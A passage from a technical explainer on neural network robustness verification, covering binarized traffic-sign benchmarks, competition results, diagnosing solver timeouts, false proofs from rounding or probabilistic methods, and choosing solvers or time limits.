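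Another option is to use a solver for true-or-false formulas. After the first layer of the 30-pixel network, every signal is −1 or 1, and each neuron in the next layer adds up 64 of them. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least 32 of the 64 terms are positive, and such solvers handle counting rules like this well. Postovan and Erașcu cite earlier work by Narodytska and colleagues that verified binarized networks this way, but only for MNIST and without convolutional layers.

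### How many neurons become unstable

The first layer of the 30-pixel network has no constant term, and each of its neurons adds and subtracts 27 pixel values. At radius ε, the sum can move by up to 27ε in either direction. Suppose all 27 values equal 100, as in an evenly lit patch, and each weight is −1 or 1. The sum is then 100 times an odd number, so it is at least 100 away from zero.

At ε = 1 and ε = 3, each neuron's input can change by at most 27 and 81, so every neuron on this patch is stable. About 30% of the neurons are unstable at ε = 5 and ε = 10, and about 56% at ε = 15. In a dark patch where every value is 24, about 30% are unstable even at ε = 1. Real patches contain edges and real filters are not random, so these shares are only illustrative. They suggest that dark photographs are harder to verify than bright ones at the same radius, and that the largest radii in the benchmark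 leave many neurons unstable. A larger image has more first-layer neurons, but these shares stay the same.

### Gradients that are zero

The sign activation is flat except at its jump, so the margin of the 30-pixel network has a zero gradient at almost every image. Projected gradient descent therefore stays at its starting point.

The same problem arises in training, which also relies on gradients. Postovan and Erașcu used a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which applies the sign function when computing the network's output but leaves it out when computing the gradient. An attack can use the same substitute gradient, or avoid gradients entirely through random sampling. The substitute is the gradient of a different function, so following it may not lower the real margin, but it gives some indication of which pixels to change.

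Zero gradients also make two of the difficulty measures from earlier sections unreliable. On the 30-pixel network, the effective gradient dimension would be close to 0 and the count of distinct gradients would be 1, as expected for a margin that is constant over the whole box. For profiling such a network, it is better to count unstable neurons or sample the margin directly.

### Results in 2023

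According to Postovan and Erașcu, none of the solvers from the 2022 competition could process these networks. In 2023, four of the seven entrants gave answers. The organisers' first count differed from their final one, as the table shows. "Penalised" covers wrong answers and counterexamples that the organisers rejected. No solver proved a property in any of the three counts.

| Solver | 2023, first count | 2023, final count | 2026 |
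|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 falsified, 3 penalised | 42 falsified | 36 falsified |
| NeuralSAT | 31 falsified, 4 penalised | 35 penalised | No answers listed |
| Marabou | 18 falsified, 1 penalised | 19 falsified | Did not enter |
| PyRAT | 7 falsified, 1 penalised | 8 falsified | 1 falsified |
| Vibecheck | Did not exist | Did not exist | 22 falsified |

Each solver gave the same total number of answers in both 2023 counts, so the scores seem to have changed because the organisers judged the answers differently. Marabou won the benchmark under the first count with 30 points, while α,β-CROWN had −60 despite finding twice as many valid counterexamples. Under the final count, α,β-CROWN led Marabou by 420 points to 190, and NeuralSAT fell to −5,250.

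Brix and colleagues explain that some tools had omitted the network's outputs from their counterexample files or given outputs that differed from the reference program's. The organisers decided to ignore the submitted outputs and recompute them from the inputs. This could explain why three solvers no longer had penalties, but not why all of NeuralSAT's answers failed. A footnote in the report attributes NeuralSAT's penalties to misread constraints in another benchmark, nn4sys, but the detailed results list no NeuralSAT penalties for nn4sys and 35 for the traffic signs.

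The jump in the sign activation may have contributed. In the second layer of the 30-pixel network, the sum of 64 terms can be exactly 0, and with random signs this would happen about one time in ten. Some programs define the sign of 0 as 0 and others as 1. Two programs that differ on this compute different scores for the same image, and the difference can be large because many neurons are affected. Rounding can have a similar effect in layers that use ordinary numbers, by giving a sum near 0 the wrong sign. A counterexample for a binarized network is therefore worth rerunning in the software that will run the network in practice.

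### Results in 2026

α,β-CROWN found six fewer counterexamples in 2026 than in 2023, and PyRAT found seven fewer. Worse software is an unlikely reason. The stricter rules on counterexamples are a better candidate, because earlier rounds accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed box. With a ReLU network, such a small excess barely changes the scores. With a sign activation, it can flip a neuron and change the predicted class. The rules still allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in the outputs, but this makes no difference for the 30-pixel network, whose scores are whole numbers. The organisers may also have drawn new images, in which case the two years are not directly comparable.

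NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and SuperSimple entered every benchmark in the main track, but Ladner and colleagues list no answers from them on the traffic signs. SuperSimple is the most informative case because it finds counterexamples only by projected gradient descent. It found as many as the best solvers on the challenging certified training benchmark, but none on the traffic signs. Zero gradients would explain this, but so would an unsupported layer.

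The running times suggest that most of the counterexamples are easy to find with a suitable search. Of the first eight instances, α,β-CROWN falsified six in about a second each and a seventh in 316 seconds, and left one unsolved. Vibecheck falsified the same six in about three seconds each and solved neither of the others. Postovan and Erașcu planned to test whether more time would settle more instances. The instance that took 316 seconds shows that a longer search can succeed where a shorter one fails, but for most of these eight, a ten-second limit would have given the same result as the 480-second limit.

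### What the solved share measures

α,β-CROWN's solved share was 93% in 2023 and 80% in 2026. On a benchmark with a mix of outcomes, shares like these would suggest a solver that can handle the networks well. Here they measure only how often it found a counterexample, and a program that cannot prove anything could in principle have matched them.

The absence of proofs is also weak evidence that the solvers are bad at proving properties. In the final count for 2023, at most 3 of the 45 instances could have been robust, and in 2026 at most 9. If the unsolved instances also have counterexamples, even a perfect solver could not have proved any instance robust.

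The high rate of counterexamples means that these classifiers are not robust at the tested radii, despite an accuracy of up to 96.5%. However, some of the counterexamples may come from images that a network misclassifies even without perturbation, since each such image yields five easy counterexamples. Postovan and Erașcu do not mention removing these images. If they kept them, the chance that at least one of the three images was misclassified is 46% for the 30-pixel network, 14% for the 48-pixel network and 10% for the 64-pixel network.

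To test how well verifiers prove robustness, the benchmark would need smaller radii or networks trained for robustness. Radii below ε = 1 are of little use, however, because ordinary image files store only whole brightness values. A box that small contains only one image that such a file could hold, the original, so a proof would have almost no bearing on real photographs. A counterexample at ε = 1 may also contain fractional pixel values that disappear when someone saves it as an ordinary image file.

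### Separating image size and radius

The published totals combine all image sizes and radii, but they still limit the possible results for each size and radius. There are 15 instances per image size and 9 per radius. α,β-CROWN left only three instances unsolved in 2023, so it must have falsified at least 12 of the 15 instances at every size and at least 6 of the 9 at every radius.

| Group | Instances | Falsified by α,β-CROWN, 2023 | Falsified by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
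|---|---|---|---|
| Each image size | 15 | 12 to 15 | 6 to 15 |
| Each radius | 9 | 6 to 9 | 0 to 9 |

In 2023, at least six of the nine images had a counterexample at ε = 1, a change of one brightness step per value. Results were similar across the three sizes that year, with 80% to 100% of instances solved at each. The 2026 totals are much less conclusive, because all nine unsolved instances could be at ε = 1, or six of the nine could be at a larger radius.

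The order of the 2026 results hints that radius affects difficulty. Instance 0 was left unsolved and instance 5 was slow, while instances 1 to 4, 6 and 7 were solved quickly. If the list goes through all five radii for one image before moving on to the next, instances 0 and 5 are both at ε = 1. Larger radii would then be easier, as expected above the critical radius.

The 45 instances also provide less information than 45 independent tests would, because they come from only nine images, three per network. A counterexample at ε = 1 falsifies all five properties for that image. Nine counterexamples at ε = 3, one for each image, would settle 36 instances.

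Even a full breakdown could not isolate the effect of image size, because the three networks differ in other ways. The 30-pixel network has no pooling or batch normalisation and misclassifies far more images than the other two. The 64-pixel network has about twice as many parameters as the 48-pixel one, and its last hidden layer has 1,024 neurons rather than 256. Postovan and Erașcu also drew a separate set of images for each network.

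A fair test would train one architecture at all three sizes and use the same photographs for each. It would also need a definition of equal perturbation across sizes. When each pixel may change independently, a 64×64 image allows finer perturbation patterns than a 30×30 image, even if both come from the same small photograph.

### ReLU networks for traffic signs

Solvers can prove properties on GTSRB when the networks use ReLUs. Bosman and colleagues' standard fully connected networks had an average proved radius of 0.007, or about 1.8 brightness steps. Four of the competition's five radii are larger than that, so many of the competition's properties would probably fail on those ReLU networks too. In 2023, the competition's binarized networks had counterexamples within a single brightness step for most images. The comparison is rough because the images, network sizes and training all differ.

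Before their own benchmark, Postovan and Erașcu knew of only one verification study on traffic signs, *OccRob* by Guo and colleagues, which deals with partly covered signs. It used fully connected ReLU networks with 70 to 1,300 neurons and only some of the GTSRB classes. With fewer classes, a proof has fewer incorrect classes to rule out, so results from such a subset don't apply to the full 43-class problem. Postovan and Erașcu also point out that the study does not report its networks' accuracy. Accuracy matters because a network that gives nearly the same scores for every image would be easy to verify but useless.

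### A detector with two varying inputs

The competition has a second traffic-sign benchmark, CCTSDB, named after a Chinese dataset. Its networks detect signs in a larger scene, while the GTSRB networks classify images that already show a single sign. The detectors have about 100,000 parameters and use convolutions, residual connections, ReLUs and max pooling, and only two of their inputs vary.

In 2023, α,β-CROWN was the only solver with results on this benchmark. It solved all 39 instances, 11 with proofs and 28 with counterexamples. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV all reached the same totals, with an average time limit of about six minutes per instance. On the GTSRB networks that year, by contrast, PyRAT found one counterexample and NNV has no answers listed.

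Having only two perturbed inputs instead of thousands probably helps a great deal, but the results don't show how much of the gap this explains, because the detectors also differ from the GTSRB networks in activation function and task. A solver's performance on one of these benchmarks is a poor predictor of its performance on the other, even though both use traffic-sign images.

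## Diagnosing a timeout

A timeout means only that one solver, with its particular settings and hardware, did not decide one instance within the time limit. It is not evidence that the image is robust or that a counterexample exists. Most solvers run an attack first, so a timeout usually means that the attack found no counterexample, but this also happens before every proof. For example, Li and Nguyen rewrote networks in a way that caused timeouts without changing whether any property held.

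### Verified accuracy as an interval

If a solver leaves some images unsolved, the true share of robust images could be higher than the verified (or certified) accuracy. In the following invented example, two solvers run on the same network and 100 images. Their bounds are equally good, but solver B has a weaker attack.

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before any change | 10 | 10 |
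| Verified | 54 | 54 |
| Falsified | 16 | 4 |
| Unsolved | 20 | 32 |
| Possible share of robust images | 54% to 74% | 54% to 86% |
| Share after dropping unsolved images | 68% | 79% |

The lower end of the interval counts every unsolved image as not robust, and the upper end counts every one as robust. Both intervals are correct, but B's is wider because B found fewer counterexamples.

Dropping the unsolved images gives B a figure of 79%, which is impossible because A's counterexamples show that at most 74% of the images are robust. It can also make the figure too low when a solver has weak bounds. A solver with 20 proofs and the same 26 counterexamples as A would leave 54 images unsolved and report 20 out of 46, or 43%, although A has proved that 54% are robust. Dropping unsolved images is accurate only if they are robust as often as the solved ones. But the solved images include all the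 easy cases, while the unsolved ones tend to have a critical radius close to ε.

The interval is separate from sampling error. With 100 images, the standard error of a share near 54% is about five percentage points. Testing more images reduces that error, but the interval narrows only if a larger share of the images is solved.

### Ruling out other failures

Diagnosing a timeout starts with checking how and when the run ended. A solver that reaches an unsupported layer may stop with an error, and a script that records every unfinished run as a timeout will hide this. The difference matters because more time can help only if the run actually timed out. Errors and timeouts can be hard to tell apart even in published results. Troxell and colleagues list PyRAT as timing out on 22 polynomial networks, but PyRAT's totals in the same paper add up only if those 22 runs count as errors or unsupported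 networks.

Running out of memory also tends to end a run early. In Bosman and colleagues' searches on CIFAR-10, errors outnumbered timeouts by about fifty to one, so treating every unfinished query as a timeout would have mislabeled most of them.

If the individual running times are missing, the average can still show that some runs stopped before the time limit. On 31 instances with a radius below the exact critical one, PyRAT left 12 unsolved and averaged 99 seconds, or about 3,070 seconds in total. Twelve runs at the 600-second limit would have taken 7,200 seconds, so most of the 12 must have stopped early. α,β-CROWN also left 12 unsolved, but it averaged 242 seconds. If those 12 runs all used the full 600 seconds, its 19 proofs averaged only about 17 seconds each.

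Running the same network and image with ε = 0 measures start-up time. The box then contains a single image, every neuron is stable and the bounds are exact apart from rounding, so almost all of the time goes into loading and preparing the network. If the solver rejects a box of zero width, a tiny radius works too. If this run takes nearly as long as one at the planned radius, the problem is probably the set-up or the size of the network rather than the search.

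### Reading the log

If the solver reached the search, the most useful numbers in its log are the lowest bound among the open cases and the number of open cases. Here are two invented runs that both timed out after 600 seconds.

| Time | Run 1: lowest bound | Run 1: open cases | Run 2: lowest bound | Run 2: open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | −2.00 | 2 | −2.00 | 2 |
| 100 s | −0.60 | 5,000 | −1.96 | 40,000 |
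| 300 s | −0.20 | 7,000 | −1.95 | 120,000 |
| 600 s | −0.04 | 1,500 | −1.94 | 240,000 |

Run 1 was probably close to finishing, because its bound had almost reached zero and the solver was closing cases faster than it opened new ones. However, the last cases may be the hardest. In run 2, the solver added about 400 open cases per second while the bound barely moved. Its splits removed very little of the relaxation error, so a somewhat longer run would probably look the same.

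A timed-out run still proves a lower limit on the margin over the whole box. This limit is the lowest bound among the open cases, because every closed case has a positive bound. If an attack found a lowest margin of 0.03, the true minimum lies between −0.04 and 0.03 in run 1. In run 2 it lies between −1.94 and 0.03, a range too wide to be much use.

If the log shows no splits, the solver spent the whole time limit on the attack or on its first bounds, and the problem is how long a single bound takes to compute. If it split but handled only a few cases per second, the network may be too large for the GPU to process many cases at once. Solvers that don't use branch and bound report other quantities. For an SMT solver, the nearest equivalent to the number of open cases is the number of partial assignments tried, and for exact star sets it is the number of sets.

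### The difficulty profile

The log records the search but not why the bounds were loose. To explain this, Troxell and colleagues combine five measurements of the instance into a difficulty profile. None of the measurements requires access to a solver's internals, so the profile can be compared across solvers.

| Component | What it measures | Sign of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| M, the sampled minimum margin | The lowest margin among points sampled from the box | Small and positive |
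| G, the interval-bound gap | How far the interval bound falls below M, relative to M | Large |
| U, the unstable fraction | The share of neurons whose intervals span zero | Close to 1 |
| A_τ, the local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of different gradients among the samples | Large |
| d_eff, the effective gradient dimension | How many inputs share the margin's sensitivity | Large |

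The interval-bound gap is

G = (M − L) / (|M| + η),

where L is the lower bound on the margin from interval arithmetic and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how G behaves. The table assumes that sampling finds the true minimum, and it ignores η.

| ε | M | L | M − L | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
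| 0.75 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | −2.3 | 2.4 | 24 |

When M is positive, G below 1 means that L is also positive, so interval bounds alone verify the instance. When G is above 1, the solver needs tighter bounds. A large G can come from loose bounds or a small margin, so G has to be read together with M. Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.2, for example, G rises by a factor of 36, but M − L grows by a factor of only 2.4. The rest of the increase comes from the margin shrinking to a fifteenth of its size.

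Troxell and colleagues preferred G to the raw difference because dividing by the margin makes G almost independent of the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10, for example, leaves G practically unchanged. However, the division also makes G sensitive to poor sampling. If the samples at ε = 1.2 had found a lowest margin of 1.0 instead of 0.1, G would be 3.3 instead of 24, and the instance would look much easier than it is. Using the lowest margin from an attack reduces this problem. If that margin is negative, the attack has found a counterexample, so the timeout needs no further diagnosis.

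G is also less informative for solvers that start from tighter bounds. Replacing L with the solver's own first bound better indicates how much work is left for splitting. In the two-neuron example at ε = 1.2, linear bounds give −1.1, which lowers the ratio from 24 to 12.

Troxell and colleagues list 22 other candidates that they tested and left out, mostly because they either correlated little with running time or timeouts, or repeated what another component measured. The rejected candidates include the number of parameters, which they say does not distinguish an easy large network from a hard small one, and the number of layers.

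### Results on instances with known answers

To test the profile, Troxell and colleagues used VeriStress-GT, their tool for building networks that are robust by construction. They ran five solvers on 225 instances, with a time limit of 600 seconds for most and 360 seconds for the polynomial networks. The table shows the number of correct proofs. A dash means the solver could not process the networks.

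| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting convolutional layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Constant output over the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Radius below the exact critical one | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
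| Neuron pairs that share a sum | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Neuron pairs never both inactive | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Lowest margin at a corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| All | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 105 |

(A summary table in the same paper gives nnenum 102 proofs, three fewer than the separate results add up to.)

Every solver that could process the 90 instances from the first four constructions proved them all without timing out. On the other 135 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 76% and NeuralSAT proved 73%, compared with 86% and 84% overall. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many easy instances the set contains.

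They also depend on how one counts unsupported networks. Marabou proved 54% of all 225 instances but 73% of the 168 it could process. PyRAT proved 71% of the full set but 86% of the 185 for which the totals record no error, about the same as α,β-CROWN. The lower figures are the right ones for choosing a tool for a mixed collection of networks, but the higher ones are more useful for diagnosing timeouts.

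Troxell and colleagues measured how well each component of the profile separates timeouts from solved cases by computing its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen timed-out instance has a higher value for that component than a randomly chosen solved one. An AUC of 0.5 means the component provides no information, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. For the minimum margin, an informative AUC would be below 0.5, because timeouts should tend to have small margins. They chart the AUCs but don't rank the components in their discussion.

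These AUCs are harder to interpret because they pool all the constructions with two older benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21. Instances from the same construction tend to have similar profiles and outcomes. A component could therefore have a high AUC just from separating the 50 contracting networks, which everyone solved, from the rest, and still be useless for predicting which of two similar instances will time out.

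Comparisons within a construction are more informative. In the networks whose lowest margin is at a corner, loose bounds are the most likely cause of the timeouts, because G grew while A_τ and d_eff stayed at or near 0. For the neuron pairs that can never both be inactive, G, U and d_eff are all large in the harder instances, so the results cannot show which matters most.

The components also interact. The unstable fraction had little effect when d_eff was small, so an instance with 80% unstable neurons is not necessarily hard.

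### Diagnosing MNIST_fc and oval21

The two older benchmarks show how to use the profile when the true answers are unknown. Every solver left a substantial share of each benchmark unsolved, but Troxell and colleagues diagnose the two differently.

In MNIST_fc, they blame loose relaxation for the 16 instances with a G of at least 200,000, which is several orders of magnitude higher than in the other 74 instances and every instance in oval21 and VeriStress-GT. With a sampled margin M of 0.5, a G that high would mean an interval bound of −100,000 or lower. Before accepting this diagnosis for an instance, one should check M, since a margin of 0.00001 and a bound of only −2 would give the same G. If M is not tiny, the next step is to compute linear bounds. If these are close to zero, G is huge only because the interval bounds are loose, and the timeout needs another explanation. If they are also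 far below zero, the diagnosis holds for solvers that use linear bounds too.

The seven oval21 instances with a d_eff above 1,000 have far smaller interval-bound gaps than the 16 MNIST instances, so Troxell and colleagues attribute their difficulty to a margin that depends on many inputs at once. This diagnosis is less certain than the one for MNIST_fc, because the difference in d_eff is partly due to image size. A stronger test would compare the seven with the other 23 oval21 instances and check whether those with a similar M and U but a lower d_eff were easier.

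Both diagnoses depend on comparing the timeout with other instances. Troxell and colleagues give no threshold above which a component makes a timeout likely, and a threshold from one solver and time limit might not apply to another. To diagnose a single timeout, it helps to also profile a few solved images from the same network.

The study has other limits. Troxell and colleagues repeated few of the runs with different random seeds because of the computation required. All five solvers ran without a graphics card, which particularly disadvantages α,β-CROWN. The main experiment contains only robust instances, so it measures the difficulty of proving robustness but not of finding counterexamples. The fully connected ReLU networks have at most 100 inputs, and the study includes no residual networks. The labels of the polynomial instances are based on a numerical search rather than a proof. Troxell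 and colleagues do not present the profile as the only predictor of running time, and it is best used to choose what to test next.

### When an answer is worse than a timeout

A timeout only widens the interval for robust accuracy, but a false proof can make it wrong. If five of solver A's 54 proofs in the invented example were false, the true share of robust images could be as low as 49%, below the lower end of the reported interval, and the error would not be visible in the results.

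The two sets of 2025 competition results from Kaulen and colleagues, one with no numerical tolerance and one with a small tolerance, give an idea of how often this might happen. With the tolerance, more counterexamples could count against other solvers' proofs. In the main track, all of the extra penalties came from five combinations of solver and benchmark:

| Solver | Benchmark | Proofs credited, no tolerance | Proofs credited, with tolerance | Extra penalties |
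|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | CIFAR-100 | 190 | 171 | 19 |
| CORA | SoundnessBench | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | SoundnessBench | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| PyRAT | MetaRoom | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| SobolBox | safeNLP (text) | 795 | 413 | 382 |

On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of the 200 instances as verified, while α,β-CROWN verified 100. But α,β-CROWN also received credit for 29 counterexamples. Together, 190 and 29 exceed the 200 instances by 19, so at least 19 instances counted as both verified and falsified. With the tolerance, the organisers penalised exactly 19 of NNV's answers, and it dropped from first place to last.

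One of NNV's methods, which uses conformal prediction, could explain this. Conformal prediction runs a model on sample inputs and uses the results to compute a range that should contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. The output can fall in that range with the chosen probability even if the property is false. For example, if counterexamples fill a billionth of the input box, a million random samples have a 99.9% chance of missing them all.

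Kaulen and colleagues say that NNV's developers chose a different approach for each benchmark, but do not say which one produced the CIFAR-100 answers. The explanation is therefore unconfirmed, though the results fit it well. Judging by the figures, NNV claimed a proof for all 171 instances without a known counterexample, including 71 that α,β-CROWN could not prove. It proved nothing that year on TinyImageNet, where the network is similar, and its CIFAR-100 count fell to 93 in 2026. Until someone confirms the method, the 171 remaining answers are weak evidence of robustness, even though nobody has refuted them.

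The false proofs on SoundnessBench are easier to judge because the α,β-CROWN team designed all 50 instances to have a counterexample, so every "verified" answer is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but claimed 12 proofs, and CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. Without the tolerance, these 30 false proofs still counted as correct, so NeuralSAT scored 420 points and CORA 180. With the tolerance, they scored −1,500 and −2,700. Kaulen and colleagues do not explain what went wrong in either solver. They plan to use known answers as the ground truth in future rounds, so the result would not depend on whether another solver finds a valid counterexample.

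### Rounding and counterexample checks

Even a bug-free solver can also produce a proof that doesn't hold for the network in use. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Programs that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different scores from the same weights.

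*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function x / (|x| + 1). On real numbers, the function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore hold for real numbers but not for the program. The paper cites earlier work in which rounding differences were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

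One response is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with about 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% and wrong on 3%, so they are not yet a practical substitute for a neural network verifier. An easier precaution is to accept a proof only if the lower bound on the margin exceeds a small buffer, such as 10⁻⁴, rather than zero. This doesn't guarantee that the program is robust, but it leaves some room for rounding in the scores.

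The competition's tolerance could cause the opposite problem, making a correct proof look false. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier rounds allowed small violations of the property's constraints, which effectively relaxed the property being checked. A network can be robust throughout the exact box and still have a counterexample just outside it, so one solver could correctly prove the original property while another correctly disproved the relaxed one.

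Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against another solver's proof only if its input lies exactly inside the box and the violation is exact. This protects correct proofs from borderline counterexamples, but it also leaves some false proofs near the decision boundary unpenalised. An unpenalised proof in the 2026 results therefore means only that no other solver produced an exact counterexample in the organisers' software environment. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is to require solvers to output their proofs of robustness, which would be a stronger check.

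## Choosing a solver, a time limit or an easier question

Once a diagnosis has ruled out errors and set-up problems, the easiest next steps are to try a simpler program, another solver or a better time limit, since these leave the property unchanged. A smaller radius, a retrained network or a probabilistic method may turn a timeout into an answer, but that answer gives a different guarantee from the one originally sought.

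### A simple pipeline first

SuperSimple runs only a gradient attack, then linear bounds, then linear bounds with optimised slopes. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a baseline to show how much a non-expert can verify with modest hardware and no paid licence. It solved 46% of the instances in the 2026 competition's main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94%. Most of the gap is in proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs.

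More than half of SuperSimple's answers come from one benchmark of small text classifiers. Nine of the main-track benchmarks test image classifiers, and on their 1,075 instances the gap is wider:

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 74 | 616 |
| Counterexamples | 213 | 259 |
| Solved share | 27% | 81% |

This understates how well a simple pipeline would do on ordinary test images. Three of the nine benchmarks, which supply 600 of the instances, exclude images that linear bounds could easily verify. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card. On the distorted MNIST digits, where only eight inputs vary, it solved 61 of 72 instances.

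It therefore makes sense to run a pipeline like this on every image and pass only the undecided ones to a full solver. The pipeline's answers still need checking, because SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results on the SAT ReLU logic problems.

### The 2026 ranking

The maximum score is 2,400, with 100 points for each of the 24 main-track benchmarks. The last column counts answers on the nine image-classifier benchmarks.

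| Place | Solver | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | Image instances solved, of 1,075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 875 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 841 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 651 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 692 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 455 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 302 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 510 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 404 |
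| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 287 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 320 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 74 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 12 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 |

For image classifiers, the ranking below second place is different. NeuralSAT solved more of these instances than PyRAT, and Bright solved more than NNV or CORA although it entered only four of the nine benchmarks. ACT's total of 320 includes the 200 vision-transformer proofs that still need confirmation.

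NeuralSAT finished behind PyRAT because of wrong answers. On the text benchmark it solved 963 of 1,080 instances, but 86 incorrect results reduced its score there to zero. If it had left those 86 unanswered, it would have gained about 89 points and taken third place. These errors are a warning for anyone who can't tolerate false answers, but the share of instances solved is also useful to someone who only wants to know which images a solver can handle.

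Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-place solver, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the techniques other solvers use: linear bounds with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics card. Stony Brook's older solver, nnenum, finished eleventh.

The organisers recorded no incorrect results in the main track for Vibecheck, a program largely written by an AI agent, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. This is good evidence that Vibecheck's proofs can be trusted, though the organisers would miss a false proof if nobody had found a counterexample.

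Competition results also tend to overstate how well solvers that need tuning would do on a new network, because teams choose their settings for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say that it runs without parameter tuning, which is an advantage on a new network. The organisers suggest less tuning in future rounds. Anyone comparing solvers on a private network should first run each with its default settings, then tune on images that are not in the final test.

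### When a second solver helps

A solver with a low total may still solve instances that the leader cannot. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measures this with the marginal contribution, which is the number of solved instances that would be lost if one solver were removed from a set:

marginal contribution of v = s(V) − s(V without v),

where s counts the instances that at least one solver in the set finishes. The thesis extends the study of 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by König and colleagues to include three solvers that use a graphics card: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB. The table covers the 2,500 ReLU instances per dataset at ε = 0.012, with one hour per solver.

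| Solvers | Dataset | Best single solver | Solved by the best | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on processors | MNIST | Verinet | 1,799 | 1,913 |
| Five on processors | CIFAR-10 | Neurify | 915 | 972 |
| Three on graphics cards | MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 |
| Three on graphics cards | CIFAR-10 | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 |

A solver with a lower total can solve more instances that the others miss. On MNIST, BaBSB solved only 358 instances, including 23 that none of the other four CPU-based solvers could solve. Verinet solved five times as many, but only 16 of those were unique to it. Among the GPU-based solvers, α,β-CROWN's marginal contribution on MNIST was zero, because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved every instance it solved.

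If two solvers finish the same instances, each has a marginal contribution of zero while the other is present, even though removing both would be a loss. König therefore also computes the Shapley value, which averages a solver's contribution over every possible order of adding the solvers to the set. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN had the highest Shapley value of the three, at 966 instances, compared with 903 for MN-BaB and 440 for BaDNB.

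The gains in the table come with a larger time budget, since each solver gets its own hour. A fairer test compares one solver running for an hour with two solvers running for half an hour each, a combination called a parallel portfolio. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and Verinet together solved 963 instances this way, 48 (about 5%) more than Neurify alone. On MNIST, Verinet and nnenum solved 1,817 instances, only 18 (about 1%) more than Verinet alone.

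Some of this complementarity comes from software support rather than better search. On CIFAR-10, König found that the CPU-based solvers mostly failed with errors related to the network's structure or with undefined errors. Together, these solvers finished 77% of the MNIST instances but only 39% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Because of these errors, the gap is poor evidence that CIFAR-10 is harder. The three GPU-based solvers together finished 92% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

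On MNIST, 94% of the instances these three solved ended in proofs, while on CIFAR-10, 96% ended in counterexamples. The best solver for the CIFAR-10 set may therefore be a poor choice for someone whose images are mostly robust.

The radius also affects how solvers compare. At ε = 0.012, Marabou finished 20 MNIST instances that no other CPU-based solver finished. Across nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, there were 784 such instances out of 22,500, more than for any of the other four solvers. Most of Marabou's advantage was at the larger radii, so a pilot comparison should use the radius planned for the full run.

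König also compared solvers at equal cost. The rented processor machine cost $0.0464 an hour and the machine with a graphics card cost $2.176, so solvers on graphics cards had a time limit of about 77 seconds instead of an hour. Solvers on graphics cards were still the most cost-efficient in many categories, but Marabou made the largest marginal contribution on the MNIST ReLU networks over the full range of radii.

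All of these solvers date from about 2022 or earlier. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other entrant on 22 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. This suggests that a portfolio would help less now, although two solvers with equal totals may have solved different instances. A second solver is still useful as a check, because if it finds a valid counterexample to a property the first claimed to prove, the proof is wrong.

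### Setting the time limit

A cumulative plot shows the number of instances solved against the time allowed, usually with time on a logarithmic scale. It is the best guide to how many more instances a solver would solve with a longer limit. The competition reports include one for each benchmark, called a "cactus plot", and anyone can draw one from a log of running times.

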